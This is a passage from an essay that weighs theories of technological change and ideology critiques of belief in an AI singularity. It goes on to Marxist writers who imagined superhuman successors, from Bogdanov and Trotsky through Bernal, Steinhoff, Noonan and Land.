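The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't expect AI to be trivial. They distinguish between inventing methods, such as language models, and the later stages in which firms build products with those methods and people adopt the products. The last and slowest stage in their framework is adaptation, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. In a later talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that this stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software.

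Evidence since 2025 supports the distinction. People took up AI far faster than electric light. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. But many people can use a technology without using it much. Narayanan, in World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, cited an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The companies that saw no return in 2025 fit the same pattern, since many had bought AI tools without reorganising their work around them.

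Narayanan's own research group found that unreliability is another obstacle. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading AI agents rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, and a firm could then hand those tasks over to it. But if the agent fails at random, it will complete a job with ten such steps correctly only about 3 per cent of the time, and someone has to check everything.

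The case is weaker on invention. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near the great moments of human scientific insight, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Four months later, as Understanding AI reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan's explanation still partly holds, because he had argued that AI does best where success is easy to verify, and a computer can verify a proof. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports his doubts with two case studies in which agents worked on research questions whose human answers were not yet public. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

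Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their emphasis. In 2025 they rejected a fast takeoff outright. In the 2026 talk, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, though he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take self-improvement seriously enough to found an organisation that will measure it. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace. AI may find drugs quickly, for instance, but trials take years. They now treat such delays as something to study and shorten, rather than as enough to settle the argument.

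An AI company is hard to fit into this account because it both invents the technology and adopts it. The steep rise in AI's share of Anthropic's code shows how fast such a company can change the way it works. The software loop needs only one adopter, and an AI company is unusually eager to adopt its own technology.

People also had to redesign factories to use electricity, and learning how took them most of the forty years. AI systems, unlike electricity, could do some of the redesigning themselves, or run new firms that have no established practices to change. Narayanan replies that a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, and that policy should prevent it. He may be right, but his reply gives a reason to slow adoption without showing that adoption will be slow.

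### Energy as the measure of progress

The American anthropologist Leslie White thought that energy mattered more than any particular invention. In *Energy and the Evolution of Culture* (1943) and later books, he argued that a culture develops as people harness more energy or use it more efficiently. He wrote this as

C = E × T,

where E is the energy harnessed per person per year, T is the efficiency of the tools that put it to work, and C is the level of cultural development.

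People who relied only on their own muscles had about a twentieth of a horsepower each. Farming raised that, because crops and animals collect solar energy for human use. White argued that culture then advanced quickly, levelled off for thousands of years and advanced again with coal and steam. In his theory, breaks in the pace of change are therefore normal, and new sources of energy cause them. Better tools also help, but only up to a limit, since an engine that already turns half its fuel into work can at most double its output from the same fuel.

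White expected that harnessing atomic energy would create a civilisation hard to imagine, and this forecast is a good test of his theory. Nuclear power stations now generate about a tenth of the world's electricity, mostly by boiling water to turn turbines, but societies with nuclear power look much like those without it.

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scientist who writes about energy, quotes White's law in *Energy and Civilization* (2017) and finds it too simple. In his view, energy limits what a society can do but doesn't determine what it achieves. He also stresses that energy systems change slowly. Coal supplied 5 per cent of the world's energy by about 1840 and took another 60 years to reach half. Oil reached 5 per cent around 1915 and supplied about 40 per cent 60 years later. Mines, pipelines and power stations last for decades, and owners seldom scrap them early.

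In *Moore's Curse* (2015), Smil complained that the rapid improvement of chips had misled people about how fast other technologies improve. Crop yields, engines and steelmaking usually improve by a few per cent a year at most. This is a serious objection to the idea that transforming software would quickly transform farms and steelworks, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion in software. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and better algorithms get more out of the same supply.

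### Machines that run on cheap labour elsewhere

White and Smil treat a machine as something that converts energy. The anthropologist Alf Hornborg, in *The Power of the Machine* (2001), argues that a machine also depends on prices, which let rich regions obtain more labour and land from others than they give in return.

Suppose a machine saves its owner 1,000 hours of work that would have cost £20,000 at £20 an hour. Making and fuelling it takes 1,500 hours of work in poorer countries, which costs £6,000 at £4 an hour. The owner buys the machine and thinks it saves labour, although it takes 500 more hours of work than it saves. If everyone earned £20 an hour, the machine would cost £30,000 and nobody would buy it.

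Hornborg's historical case is the British cotton industry. In *Footprints in the Cotton Fields* (2006), he compared cotton cloth that Britain sold in 1850 with raw cotton of the same price. He estimated that the raw cotton Britain received had taken more hours of labour to produce than the cloth, many of them worked by enslaved people, and dozens of times as much land. The mills looked productive partly because their cotton was grown on land outside Britain.

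If all machines worked like the one in the example, full automation for everyone would be impossible, because the poor regions that supply the labour would have nobody to supply it to them. But a combine harvester saves far more hours than people spend making and fuelling it, regardless of wages. AI depends on mines and on low-paid workers who label data, but a company can train a model once and serve hundreds of millions of people with it, so very little of that labour goes into serving each person. Hornborg shows that cheap labour and land can make a machine profitable, but not that every machine needs them.

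### Trends that people keep going

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years. The doubling, known as Moore's law, continued for decades, and Kurzweil and others extrapolate from trends like this.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argues that trends of this kind last partly because people believe they will. A company that designs processors has to guess what factories will be able to make when its design is ready, and the makers of factory equipment have to guess what their customers will want. If they all expect a doubling in two years, each expects to lose business by planning for less, so they all spend what it takes to keep up. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what suppliers would have to achieve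 and by what year.

Donald MacKenzie's clearest evidence that a technology's development depends on its customers is in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of missile guidance. American nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate for decades because engineers promoted accuracy and officers who wanted to hit Soviet missile silos paid for it. Airlines bought related navigation equipment, but once its error was down to about one nautical mile per hour of flight, they had little use for more accuracy, so manufacturers competed on reliability and price instead.

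Anyone who extrapolates a curve therefore assumes that people will keep paying for the progress it shows. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A chart of components per chip doesn't show that effort, so readers can't tell from it whether the effort is about to stop growing.

A trend that rests on expectations can still be very durable, because companies respond to an obstacle by spending more. But expectations aren't enough by themselves. Chipmakers also planned for ever faster clock speeds, until overheating stopped the increases in the mid-2000s. MacKenzie explains why a trend has lasted, but judging whether it will continue requires looking at budgets and physics.

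Beliefs about AI can either slow its progress or speed it up. Jedlička expected the prediction of a singularity to provoke strikes and revolts, but investors who believe the same prediction fund data centres, which makes rapid progress more likely. If investors lost faith, progress could slow well before it reached any technical limit.

### Which accounts rule out a break?

| Account | Verdict on a discontinuous transition |
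|---|---|
| Recombination (Arthur) | Allows one and expects bursts. Lasting acceleration depends on how fast old inventions become useless. |
| Long waves (Perez) | Expects repeated upheavals in industry and institutions, but has no mechanism for permanently faster growth. |
| Slow diffusion (David, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Delays one by decades outside the laboratory. |
| Energy (White) | Expects one when people harness a major new source of energy. |
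| Energy (Smil) | Slows any break that requires new mines, power stations and factories. |
| Unequal exchange (Hornborg) | Forbids automated abundance for the whole world, but not for part of it. |
| Social shaping (MacKenzie) | Silent. A break could occur or not, depending on what people pay for and what physics allows. |

Only Hornborg rules anything out entirely, and even he accepts that one country or company could pull far ahead by drawing on everyone else's labour and land. That would still be a break in history for the people left behind.

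## The argument that belief in a singularity is ideology

Many critics of the singularity argue that people believe in it because the belief suits those who build and finance AI. These critics say little about patents, factories or power stations. When they call the belief an ideology, they may be making any of three charges.

In a 1981 chapter that Eagleton (1994) reprinted in *Ideology*, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three ways in which a belief may be ideological. It may be ideological because of its content, for instance because it is false or confuses one kind of claim with another; because of its origin, if people hold it from motives they could not admit to; or because of its function, if it helps some people to dominate others.

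Suppose a Victorian mill owner believes that factory work is good for children. We would examine the children to find out whether he is wrong. We would check whether he believes it for bad reasons by asking if he would still think so if he employed only adults. We would look at how parents and Parliament responded to the belief to find out whether it keeps children in the mills. These three questions could have different answers.

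### Technology as fate

In 2013, Michael Rectenwald attacked the content of the belief from a Marxist position in the journal Insurgent Notes. He targeted Kurzweil, who plots the evolution of matter, life and machines on a single graph. Rectenwald calls this a trick because it treats everything on the graph as information from the start, which makes it unsurprising that computers absorb it all at the end. He calls the resulting view techno-determinist, meaning that it treats technology as moving in its own direction and taking society with it. For Marx, whether a machine is worth using under capitalism depends on what labour costs, so wages help determine which machines people build.

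Rectenwald also accuses Kurzweil's followers of fetishism. Marx used this word for the mistake of treating a relation between people as a property of things, as when a shopper thinks of a coat's price as a feature of the coat, like its colour. Rectenwald uses it more loosely, for paying too much attention to technologies such as brain uploading that would reach the wealthy first. Marx's stricter meaning suits the case better. MacKenzie showed that Moore's law held because companies kept deciding to pay for it, even though it looks like a fact about chips.

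Geuss calls it objectification when people mistake their own activity for a natural process outside their control. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, finds this mistake among both optimists and pessimists, who usually assume that general AI is inevitable and evolves independently of anyone's political or economic aims.

Rectenwald thinks believers in the singularity partly recognize that it isn't inevitable. In an open letter, they asked the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to take their solutions to the world's problems seriously, and people don't usually petition for something that is bound to happen. Someone who is sure a flood is coming may still petition for boats, so the letter doesn't quite contradict a belief in inevitability. But it does suggest that they thought the result depended partly on governments.

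The objection works against Kurzweil and against Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can. It doesn't work against Chalmers, who allows for defeaters, or against anyone who claims only that research will accelerate if AI does it and λ exceeds β. A person who believes this can also believe that a parliament could prevent the acceleration.

Geuss describes another mistake that bears on inevitability, which is to justify one's actions with a self-fulfilling belief as if it were an independent fact. For example, people who think that members of some group are lazy and unreliable may treat them in ways that make them so. There is nothing wrong with holding such a belief as long as one knows that it is self-fulfilling. Fisher and Severini think that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across many kinds of task, does become inevitable, it will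 largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that says "it's coming anyway, so we had better build it" is then justifying its spending with an outcome that the spending helps to bring about.

But a self-fulfilling belief does come true, so this can't show that there will be no singularity.

### Eugenic roots and the wish for more

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known argument from origins in a 2024 paper, in which they ask how AGI became a widely accepted goal. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they trace the values behind much of this goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

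TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Effective altruists use evidence to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

Jaiswal (2025) traces the movements' origins in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary with the same title as the paper. The eugenicists who followed Francis Galton wanted to improve the "human stock" by influencing who had children. Some of their successors developed transhumanism, and by the 1990s genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share these roots, many of their members, a preoccupation with IQ, and an expectation of either paradise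 or doom. They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold such views, but think the ideologies drive the race to build it anyway.

Part of this history is beyond dispute. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. It is more doubtful that the seven movements form a single ideology. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label is useful to outsiders, because people in Silicon Valley who disagree fiercely often share assumptions they don't notice. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both expect AI to shape the future more than almost anything else. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have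 no interest in becoming posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

The genealogy also does not apply to some of the best arguments for a singularity. Charles Jones devised his research equation to explain economic growth, and it has nothing to do with improving the human stock.

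Gebru and Torres have another argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society quotes, they argue that engineers can test a system only if it was built for a defined purpose. Engineers can check how well a translation program translates, for example, but nobody can list everything that an "everything machine" ought to do. If Gebru and Torres are right, this is a reason not to build AGI, but not a reason to think that it can't be built.

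In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker focuses more on the present motives for belief in a singularity than on its intellectual origins. He describes an ideology of technological salvation that turns every problem into a technical one, suits an industry in need of perpetual growth, and promises escape from all limits, including death. Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, reports that Becker considers separately whether superintelligence, immortality and space settlement are feasible, whether they are desirable, and what their advocates want. He is right to separate these questions, because the motives of advocates such as Jeff Bezos don't affect the physics of space travel.

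Becker does have revealing material on motives. In one clip he shows, Bezos calls stasis the greatest problem facing humanity, because people who stayed on Earth would have to cap their numbers and their energy use. In another, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says climate change won't be particularly hard to address once there is a really powerful superintelligence. A man whose fortune depends on growth has an obvious reason to like such ideas. But other people may like them for other reasons, and why someone likes an idea doesn't affect whether it is true.

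### Inevitability as a political device

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), the digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan focuses on what belief in superintelligence does. He describes a process he calls "the manufacture of inevitability", in which forecasts attract the resources that help fulfil them. Forecasters say that AGI is five to twenty years away, which is near enough to justify huge investments now and far enough off to postpone any reckoning. Investors put in money because AGI seems close. Researchers follow the money, universities set up centres to study the problem, and governments hold back from regulating for fear of handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI go short of funds, which narrows the possible futures towards the one forecast. O'Sullivan argues that executives who say nobody can stop progress mean "you can't stop us".

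Geuss distinguishes beliefs that justify domination from beliefs that merely stabilise it. Tenants who think that God gave the landlord his land think they owe him rent. If they think instead that his men will beat anyone who refuses, they pay just as regularly but don't think he deserves it. Belief in inevitability can stabilise AI companies' power by persuading people that resistance is useless, even if they don't think the companies should have that power. People who dread superintelligence may therefore be as easy to govern as people who long for it. Some executives add that only they are responsible enough to build it, which is an attempt to justify their power.

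Geuss also discusses a reading of Marx on which an ideology is any outlook that holds back the productive forces. On that reading, a belief that draws hundreds of billions into new machines would be the opposite of an ideology, and a campaign against AI would fit the definition better. Few of the critics would accept this, but a Marxist who shares Cohen's view of history can't easily dismiss it.

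O'Sullivan's best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, employees threatened to leave, and Altman soon returned. O'Sullivan concludes that people set aside the talk of saving humanity when it clashes with the interests of capital. That seems right, but it fits poorly with his larger claim. Microsoft prevailed because it had money and jobs to offer, and it would have had them whatever anyone believed about superintelligence.

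His evidence on regulation is also ambiguous. He argues that the story helps companies avoid oversight, yet the rules he cites, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order and the European Union's AI Act, put extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. Fisher and Severini report that Andreessen accuses some pessimists of wanting such regulation because it would protect established firms from new competitors. Either light or heavy regulation would therefore confirm that the companies benefit from the story. To test the charge, a critic has to say beforehand which outcome would count against it.

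O'Sullivan's complaint about distraction is easier to test. He thinks talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. However, legislators and research funders may respond differently because they have limited time and money.

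It also matters whether the people who tell the story believe it. Engels held that ideologists don't know their own real motives. O'Sullivan, by contrast, describes "very intentional political work". If executives made up the story to raise money, they are marketing, and the ideology belongs to the people they convince.

### When a belief's origin counts as evidence

Even if the critics are right about both the origin and the function of the belief, it doesn't follow that there will be no singularity. Inferring that a belief is false from how it arose is called the genetic fallacy. Galton, the founder of eugenics, developed regression, a method for measuring how one quantity varies with another, while researching heredity. Statisticians use it every day, and his reasons for wanting it don't make it work any less well.

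A belief's function doesn't show that it is false either. Soap manufacturers profit from the belief that germs cause disease, but the belief is still true. Armesilla Conde (2021), in *A Marxist Transhumanism?*, calls existing transhumanism an ideology that justifies the capitalist social order. He also proposes a Marxist transhumanism, so he evidently doesn't think an idea is false just because capitalists find it useful.

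Rectenwald's career illustrates the point. He later abandoned Marxism, and in 2024 he sought the Libertarian Party's nomination for US president. Anyone could invent a discreditable motive for the essay or for his change of view, but neither would affect whether his 2013 objection to Kurzweil's graph is sound.

The origins of a belief do matter when its popularity is used as evidence that it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no guide to the temperature, even on days when it happens to be right. Similarly, if people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, its popularity is no evidence for it.

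Suppose you think there is an even chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. Suppose also that 90 per cent of AI executives would predict it if it were coming, and that 85 per cent would predict it even if it weren't, because their investors like to hear it. An executive's prediction should then raise your estimate from 50 per cent to only about 51. If 90 per cent of independent researchers would predict AGI if it were coming, but only 30 per cent if it weren't, the same prediction from one of them should raise your estimate to 75 per cent.

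Exposing the executive's interest therefore returns the estimate to about where it started. To lower it below 50 per cent, the critic needs evidence about machines, research or the economy.

Fisher and Severini give an example of how popularity can mislead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public, the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on surveys of experts to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by the middle of the century. But people who think AGI is a meaningful idea are more likely to answer questions about it. In one survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, so to some extent the respondents were people who were already interested.

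The source of a claim hardly matters when others can check it. When Anthropic's mathematician announced the Riemann proof, the newly public company had every reason to want good news, but a computer can check the proof independently of the company's interests. Nobody can check a forecast for 2031 that way today, so it makes sense to ask who is making it and what they stand to gain.

Geuss considers whether showing where a belief came from could ever do more than this. Suppose an ageing billionaire believes in the singularity only because he is afraid of death, and could not admit this to himself without seeing that he had no other reason to believe it. Showing him his motive would take away the belief. But if he has also read Chalmers and finds the argument convincing, he can admit his fear and go on believing. So this kind of criticism works only on people who have nothing else to support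 their belief.

### Sceptics have interests and assumptions too

Disbelief in a singularity can be just as convenient as belief. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades financing doubt about whether smoking causes lung cancer. An AI company that wanted to avoid safety rules would benefit if legislators dismissed dangerous AI as science fiction, and translators and novelists have good reason to hope that machines will never write well.

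Some warnings are also bad for business. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI, and in the same month signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction. O'Sullivan would answer that warnings advertise the power of the product and make those who issue them look indispensable. This is plausible when the speaker runs a company racing to build AI, but less so when he resigns, and it can't explain why some people want the whole industry to stop. If promises, warnings and calls for a ban all count as promotion, no statement could count as evidence against the charge.

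Sincere people can still be wrong. Fisher and Severini note that Hinton has attributed his concern about extinction to being "mildly depressed".

Their argument that the dispute is mostly about history applies to both camps, which they call transformationalists and sceptics. Kurzweil assumes that past exponential trends will continue. Theodore Modis, his most persistent opponent, assumes that whatever grows under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use, which he expected to settle at about 72 per cent. In the United States it has since passed 90 per cent. Modis had said that the forecast should not be taken as scientific, but an S-curve has a ceiling by definition, so fitting any S-curve to the history of technology assumes the limit that the sceptic is trying to prove. Kurzweil replied that they merely disagreed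 about when the curves would flatten.

Other sceptics consider only shorter periods. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. This caution is sensible, but a ten-year estimate can't support conclusions about the following thirty years.

Fisher and Severini still think that the transformationalists have more to prove, since they have to show that machines can be intelligent, that the long-run pattern of history will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. To call transformation inevitable, they have to be certain of all three. This is a fair demand of Kurzweil. The argument for an intelligence explosion rests on less, because it predicts a departure from the old trend. It requires that returns to research be high enough once AI does the work, which could be true even if technology had never grown exponentially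 before.

### The stall that did not happen

In the autumn of 2025 the editors of *n+1*, an American literary magazine, urged readers to refuse AI in creative work. They called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest marketing feat, argued that language models only recombine their training text, and predicted that the technology's rapid improvement, which they thought was already slowing, would stall. *Marxism in the Age of AI* (Villarreal, 2026) quotes the editorial at length as typical of the left-wing press, though Villarreal is himself a Marxist who expects AGI by 2040.

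AI progress did not stall. By October 2026, when Villarreal was writing, AI had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and AI agents had broken into real computer systems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. The AI bubble had not burst by the time of Anthropic's record IPO, though the editors had also predicted that it would. It still could, but Perez would expect the technology to survive the crash.

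The editors may have been right about the marketing, but their forecast depended on the other premise, that a machine which recombines old material will soon run out of new things to do. Villarreal concedes that most of the mathematical breakthroughs came from applying known techniques where nobody had tried them. But human mathematicians also make discoveries this way, and according to Arthur, so do inventors. The fact that a machine only recombines old material is therefore a poor reason to expect progress to stop.

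In *Language Machines* (2025), Leif Weatherby, who studies language and digital culture, calls the habit of mind behind such arguments "remainder humanism", which means defining the human as whatever machines can't yet do. When machines could only calculate, people could say that chess took real thought. After computers won at chess, people could point to conversation, and then to creativity. The remainder shrinks each time a machine learns to do something new. Villarreal finds the habit in *n+1* and in newspaper columns about what AI can never replace. He even detects some hesitation in Weatherby, who accepts that language models really use language, including its meaning, but won't call this intelligence.

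O'Sullivan makes the opposite complaint, that people have been saying since the middle of the last century that AGI is a couple of decades away. Both complaints are fair, but past failed predictions don't prove that the next one will fail. The remainder of abilities that machines lack might keep shrinking without ever disappearing. To escape Weatherby's criticism, a sceptic would have to say in advance which ability machines can't acquire, and explain why.

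Remainder humanism is also a risky basis for politics. If writers deserve protection because machines write badly, they lose their claim to it when the machines improve. The editors of *n+1* could instead have argued that people should be able to refuse AI in creative work no matter how good it gets.

### Who decides

O'Sullivan's proposals have the advantage that, by his account, none of them depends on whether AGI arrives. He wants workers to share in decisions about the algorithms that manage them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He also wants key computing resources to be publicly or cooperatively owned, and systems to be proven safe before they go into use. Citizens can debate whether anyone should build a superintelligence without understanding the technology, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

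The critics are most convincing here. Progress depends on continued spending, which boards, investors and governments choose to provide, and those who call the result inevitable are hiding those choices. Critics can also fairly object when companies present a question about ownership or accountability as a technical problem for their own safety teams. A believer in the intelligence explosion can accept all of this, and has more reason than most people to care who controls the laboratory.

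But these criticisms don't show that the feedback will fail. A laboratory might have greedy owners, eugenicist forerunners and dishonest publicity, and still get returns to research of 1.5. If the public came to believe that superintelligence was only a story, nobody outside the laboratory would prepare for it, and the owners would be freer to do as they liked.

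## Marxists and others who join the two views

Since before the Russian Revolution, some Marxists have hoped for superhuman successors instead of dismissing that hope as a capitalist fantasy. A writer can join the two views by accepting that minds greater than ours are possible, by explaining how economic and class forces would produce them, or by wanting them to exist, though few writers do all three.

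### Blood, training and surgery

Alexander Bogdanov, a physician who led the Bolsheviks with Lenin until the two fell out, set his novel *Red Star* (1908) in a communist society on Mars, where people prolong their lives by exchanging blood. Each partner is supposed to gain what his own blood lacks. Bogdanov saw the exchanges as political as well as medical, since comrades would share life itself. In 1926 he became head of a blood transfusion institute in Moscow, where he tried them on himself. He died in 1928 after exchanging blood with a student who had malaria and tuberculosis, though the student recovered.

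The Martians in Bogdanov's novel are running short of resources, and one of them calmly argues for exterminating humanity and settling the Earth. The others decide against it, but Bogdanov evidently didn't think that abolishing classes would by itself make an advanced society safe for a less advanced one.

Trotsky, in *Literature and Revolution* (1924), expected communists to redesign the human body once they had a planned economy. He saw history as the removal of blind forces from one field after another. Science had replaced routine in industry, revolutions had overthrown monarchs, and planning was replacing the market. The human organism would come last, when people would bring breathing, digestion and reproduction under conscious control and apply "artificial selection and psycho-physical training" to their own species. They would create a "higher social biologic type", and the average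 person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx.

Trotsky also thought that under communism new inventions would break up each way of life almost before it had formed. This is accelerating change, the mildest of the four senses of "singularity". Trotsky's idea of artificial selection complicates the genealogy that Gebru and Torres trace from eugenics to Silicon Valley, because some revolutionary leftists also wanted to breed better humans.

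Trotsky's superman still has a body of flesh, but the physicist J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He complained that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in his food, though his brain is what counts. Bernal imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, keep it alive with an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to telescopes, radios and mechanical limbs. Brains linked by radio would share their memories, so that a group could outlive all its original members. Synthetic parts could replace brain cells without interrupting consciousness, an idea that Moravec took up sixty years later with his robot surgeon. Eventually, humanity's descendants would live in space and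 might contain no organic material.

Bernal gave a post-biological successor to humanity, or something like it, about an even chance. In his scenario, only scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, would become a new species. The rest might stay on Earth in a "human zoo", managed so well that they wouldn't notice they were in one.

Bernal doubted that a capitalist state would let a scientific corporation become rich and powerful enough to do all this, so he thought the world would probably have to pass through proletarian dictatorship first. Under a secure Soviet state, he expected the scientific institutions to gradually become the government. He was wrong about capitalism, as Anthropic's record flotation shows. He was more perceptive about what held the species together. Laboratories needed more and more routine workers, and science had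 to recruit from the whole population because nobody could tell which infant would turn out to be a genius. An AI that did research would remove both needs, just as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove the state's need for taxpayers and soldiers.

Marxism may have done little to lead Bernal to these ideas. According to an essay on his life published by Verso, he wrote the book before and while he was becoming a Marxist. He also has the workers hand class rule to the scientists, whereas Marx wanted them to end it.

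Bogdanov, Trotsky and Bernal all expected people to improve themselves deliberately, but none of them described machines that design better machines. Bernal came closest when he predicted that machinery would one day be used for discovery rather than production.

### Is Marxism already transhumanist?

Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, argues that these writers were consistent and that most other Marxists are not.

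Adam Smith thought that people divide up their work because human nature inclines them to barter. Marxists answer that particular societies produced this inclination. Steinhoff asks why they apply such criticism only to the past. If human nature has been changing all along, Marxists have no grounds for treating its present form as final, including the body as well as habits and desires. He calls this step a "temporal inversion" of historical materialism, meaning that the theory should be applied to the future.

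Steinhoff then appeals to suffering. Marx held that people suffer partly because the things they need lie outside them. People would go hungry even without landlords, although Marx noted that hunger satisfied by eating cooked meat with a fork differs from hunger satisfied by tearing at raw flesh. Steinhoff complains that most Marxists fight suffering caused by class but accept suffering caused by the body. Trotsky fought both, and saw no point in rising against God, kings and capital only to submit to "the dark laws of heredity". The Italian philologist Sebastiano Timpanaro agreed that nature oppresses people but thought communism could not overcome this oppression. Steinhoff thinks Timpanaro accepted this limit because he did not extend Marx's idea of the human to the future.

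Steinhoff is right that a Marxist can't object to changing human nature simply because it is human nature. But even if history made us what we are and can remake us, it doesn't follow that we should let it, or in which direction. Steinhoff describes his argument as mainly about what humans are rather than about ethics, which leaves suffering as the ethical reason for the change. Suffering is a good reason to cure diseases but a much weaker reason to replace people with beings that have no bodies.

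Steinhoff doesn't trust technology companies with the project. According to Noonan's summary, he argued in a 2014 article that transhumanists fail to see how institutions shape which technologies people develop and what they use them for. This view would combine transhumanist ambition with a Marxist theory of society. *Inhuman Power*, which Steinhoff wrote with Nick Dyer-Witheford and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen in 2019, warns of a capitalism that no longer needs human beings.

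### Noonan's defence of needy beings

Jeffrey Noonan, a Canadian philosopher, agrees with Steinhoff that Marx thought people transform themselves. He also accepts that a superintelligent computer may be possible, but he rejects the goal.

In his view Marxism addresses exploitation, alienation and oppression among beings with bodies, who depend on nature and on one another. Because such beings never have enough of everything, they must decide who gets what, and socialists want everyone to share in the decision. Needs also create ties, and much of the bond between a father and his baby begins with things like getting up at three in the morning to feed it. A superintelligence that could have anything by thinking of it would need nobody, so it would have no such ties and no use for socialism or any other political theory.

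Such a being would make the problem of exploitation disappear without solving it. Noonan compares the transhumanist goal to euthanasia, which also ends a patient's suffering. He expects a superintelligence to be, at best, indifferent to the people who remain.

He has no objection to medicine. A socialist society could develop vaccines and keep lengthening lives without a fixed limit, so long as people kept the needs that bind them together. He thinks they would eventually feel that they had lived long enough and make room for the next generation. He is closer to Steinhoff than he first appears, since he reserves the word "transhumanism" for complete escape from the body and counts milder improvements as humanism. Steinhoff could still ask which needs are worth keeping, since hunger brings people together for meals but few people would miss toothache.

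### If superintelligence comes soon

Noonan's case depends partly on timing. In 2021, he expected the kind of superintelligence Kurzweil predicts to be at least decades away, and probably centuries. He argued that people engage in politics for the sake of tomorrow, not for a world 100,000 years away. Anyone who cares mainly about the distant superintelligence will see class struggle as noise that interrupts technical progress.

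That estimate was common in 2021, but it is much harder to defend now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and does a growing share of AI research. If a superintelligence might arrive within twenty years, the argument from time fails. It may even support the opposite conclusion, because whether anyone should build one becomes as immediate a political question as wages or rent.

The rest of the argument still holds, because people's needs bind them together whenever superintelligence arrives, and an indifferent superintelligence is more worrying if it is close. Noonan also proposed that socialists should reject any technology that would destroy the bodily needs on which social ties rest. That is advice for remote descendants if such technology is centuries away, but a reason to campaign for a ban if it is twenty years away.

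Noonan pays little attention to what would come before superintelligence. The superintelligence he has in mind creates whatever it wants by thinking of it, but a machine that does a laboratory's research is far less powerful. When such a machine started work, people would still have to eat, and most would still have a landlord and an employer. Its owners could use it to design medicines or to get rid of staff. Marxism would become obsolete only if machines reached something like Kurzweil's end point, and until then its questions about ownership would matter more than they do today.

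### Land's capitalist machine

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, draws on Marx to argue that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one self-developing process, and that people are its temporary components.

Land took his reading of Marx from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They developed Marx's remark that capitalism dissolves every fixed arrangement, turning serfs into workers who can leave and ancestral land into something people can sell. They called this deterritorialisation. They thought capitalism also uses the state and the family to rebuild order whenever this goes too far, and so keeps pushing back its own limit. They wondered whether revolutionaries should "accelerate the process" of the market's dissolving rather than resist it. Land kept the idea of acceleration and treated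 the rebuilding of order as little more than a brake.

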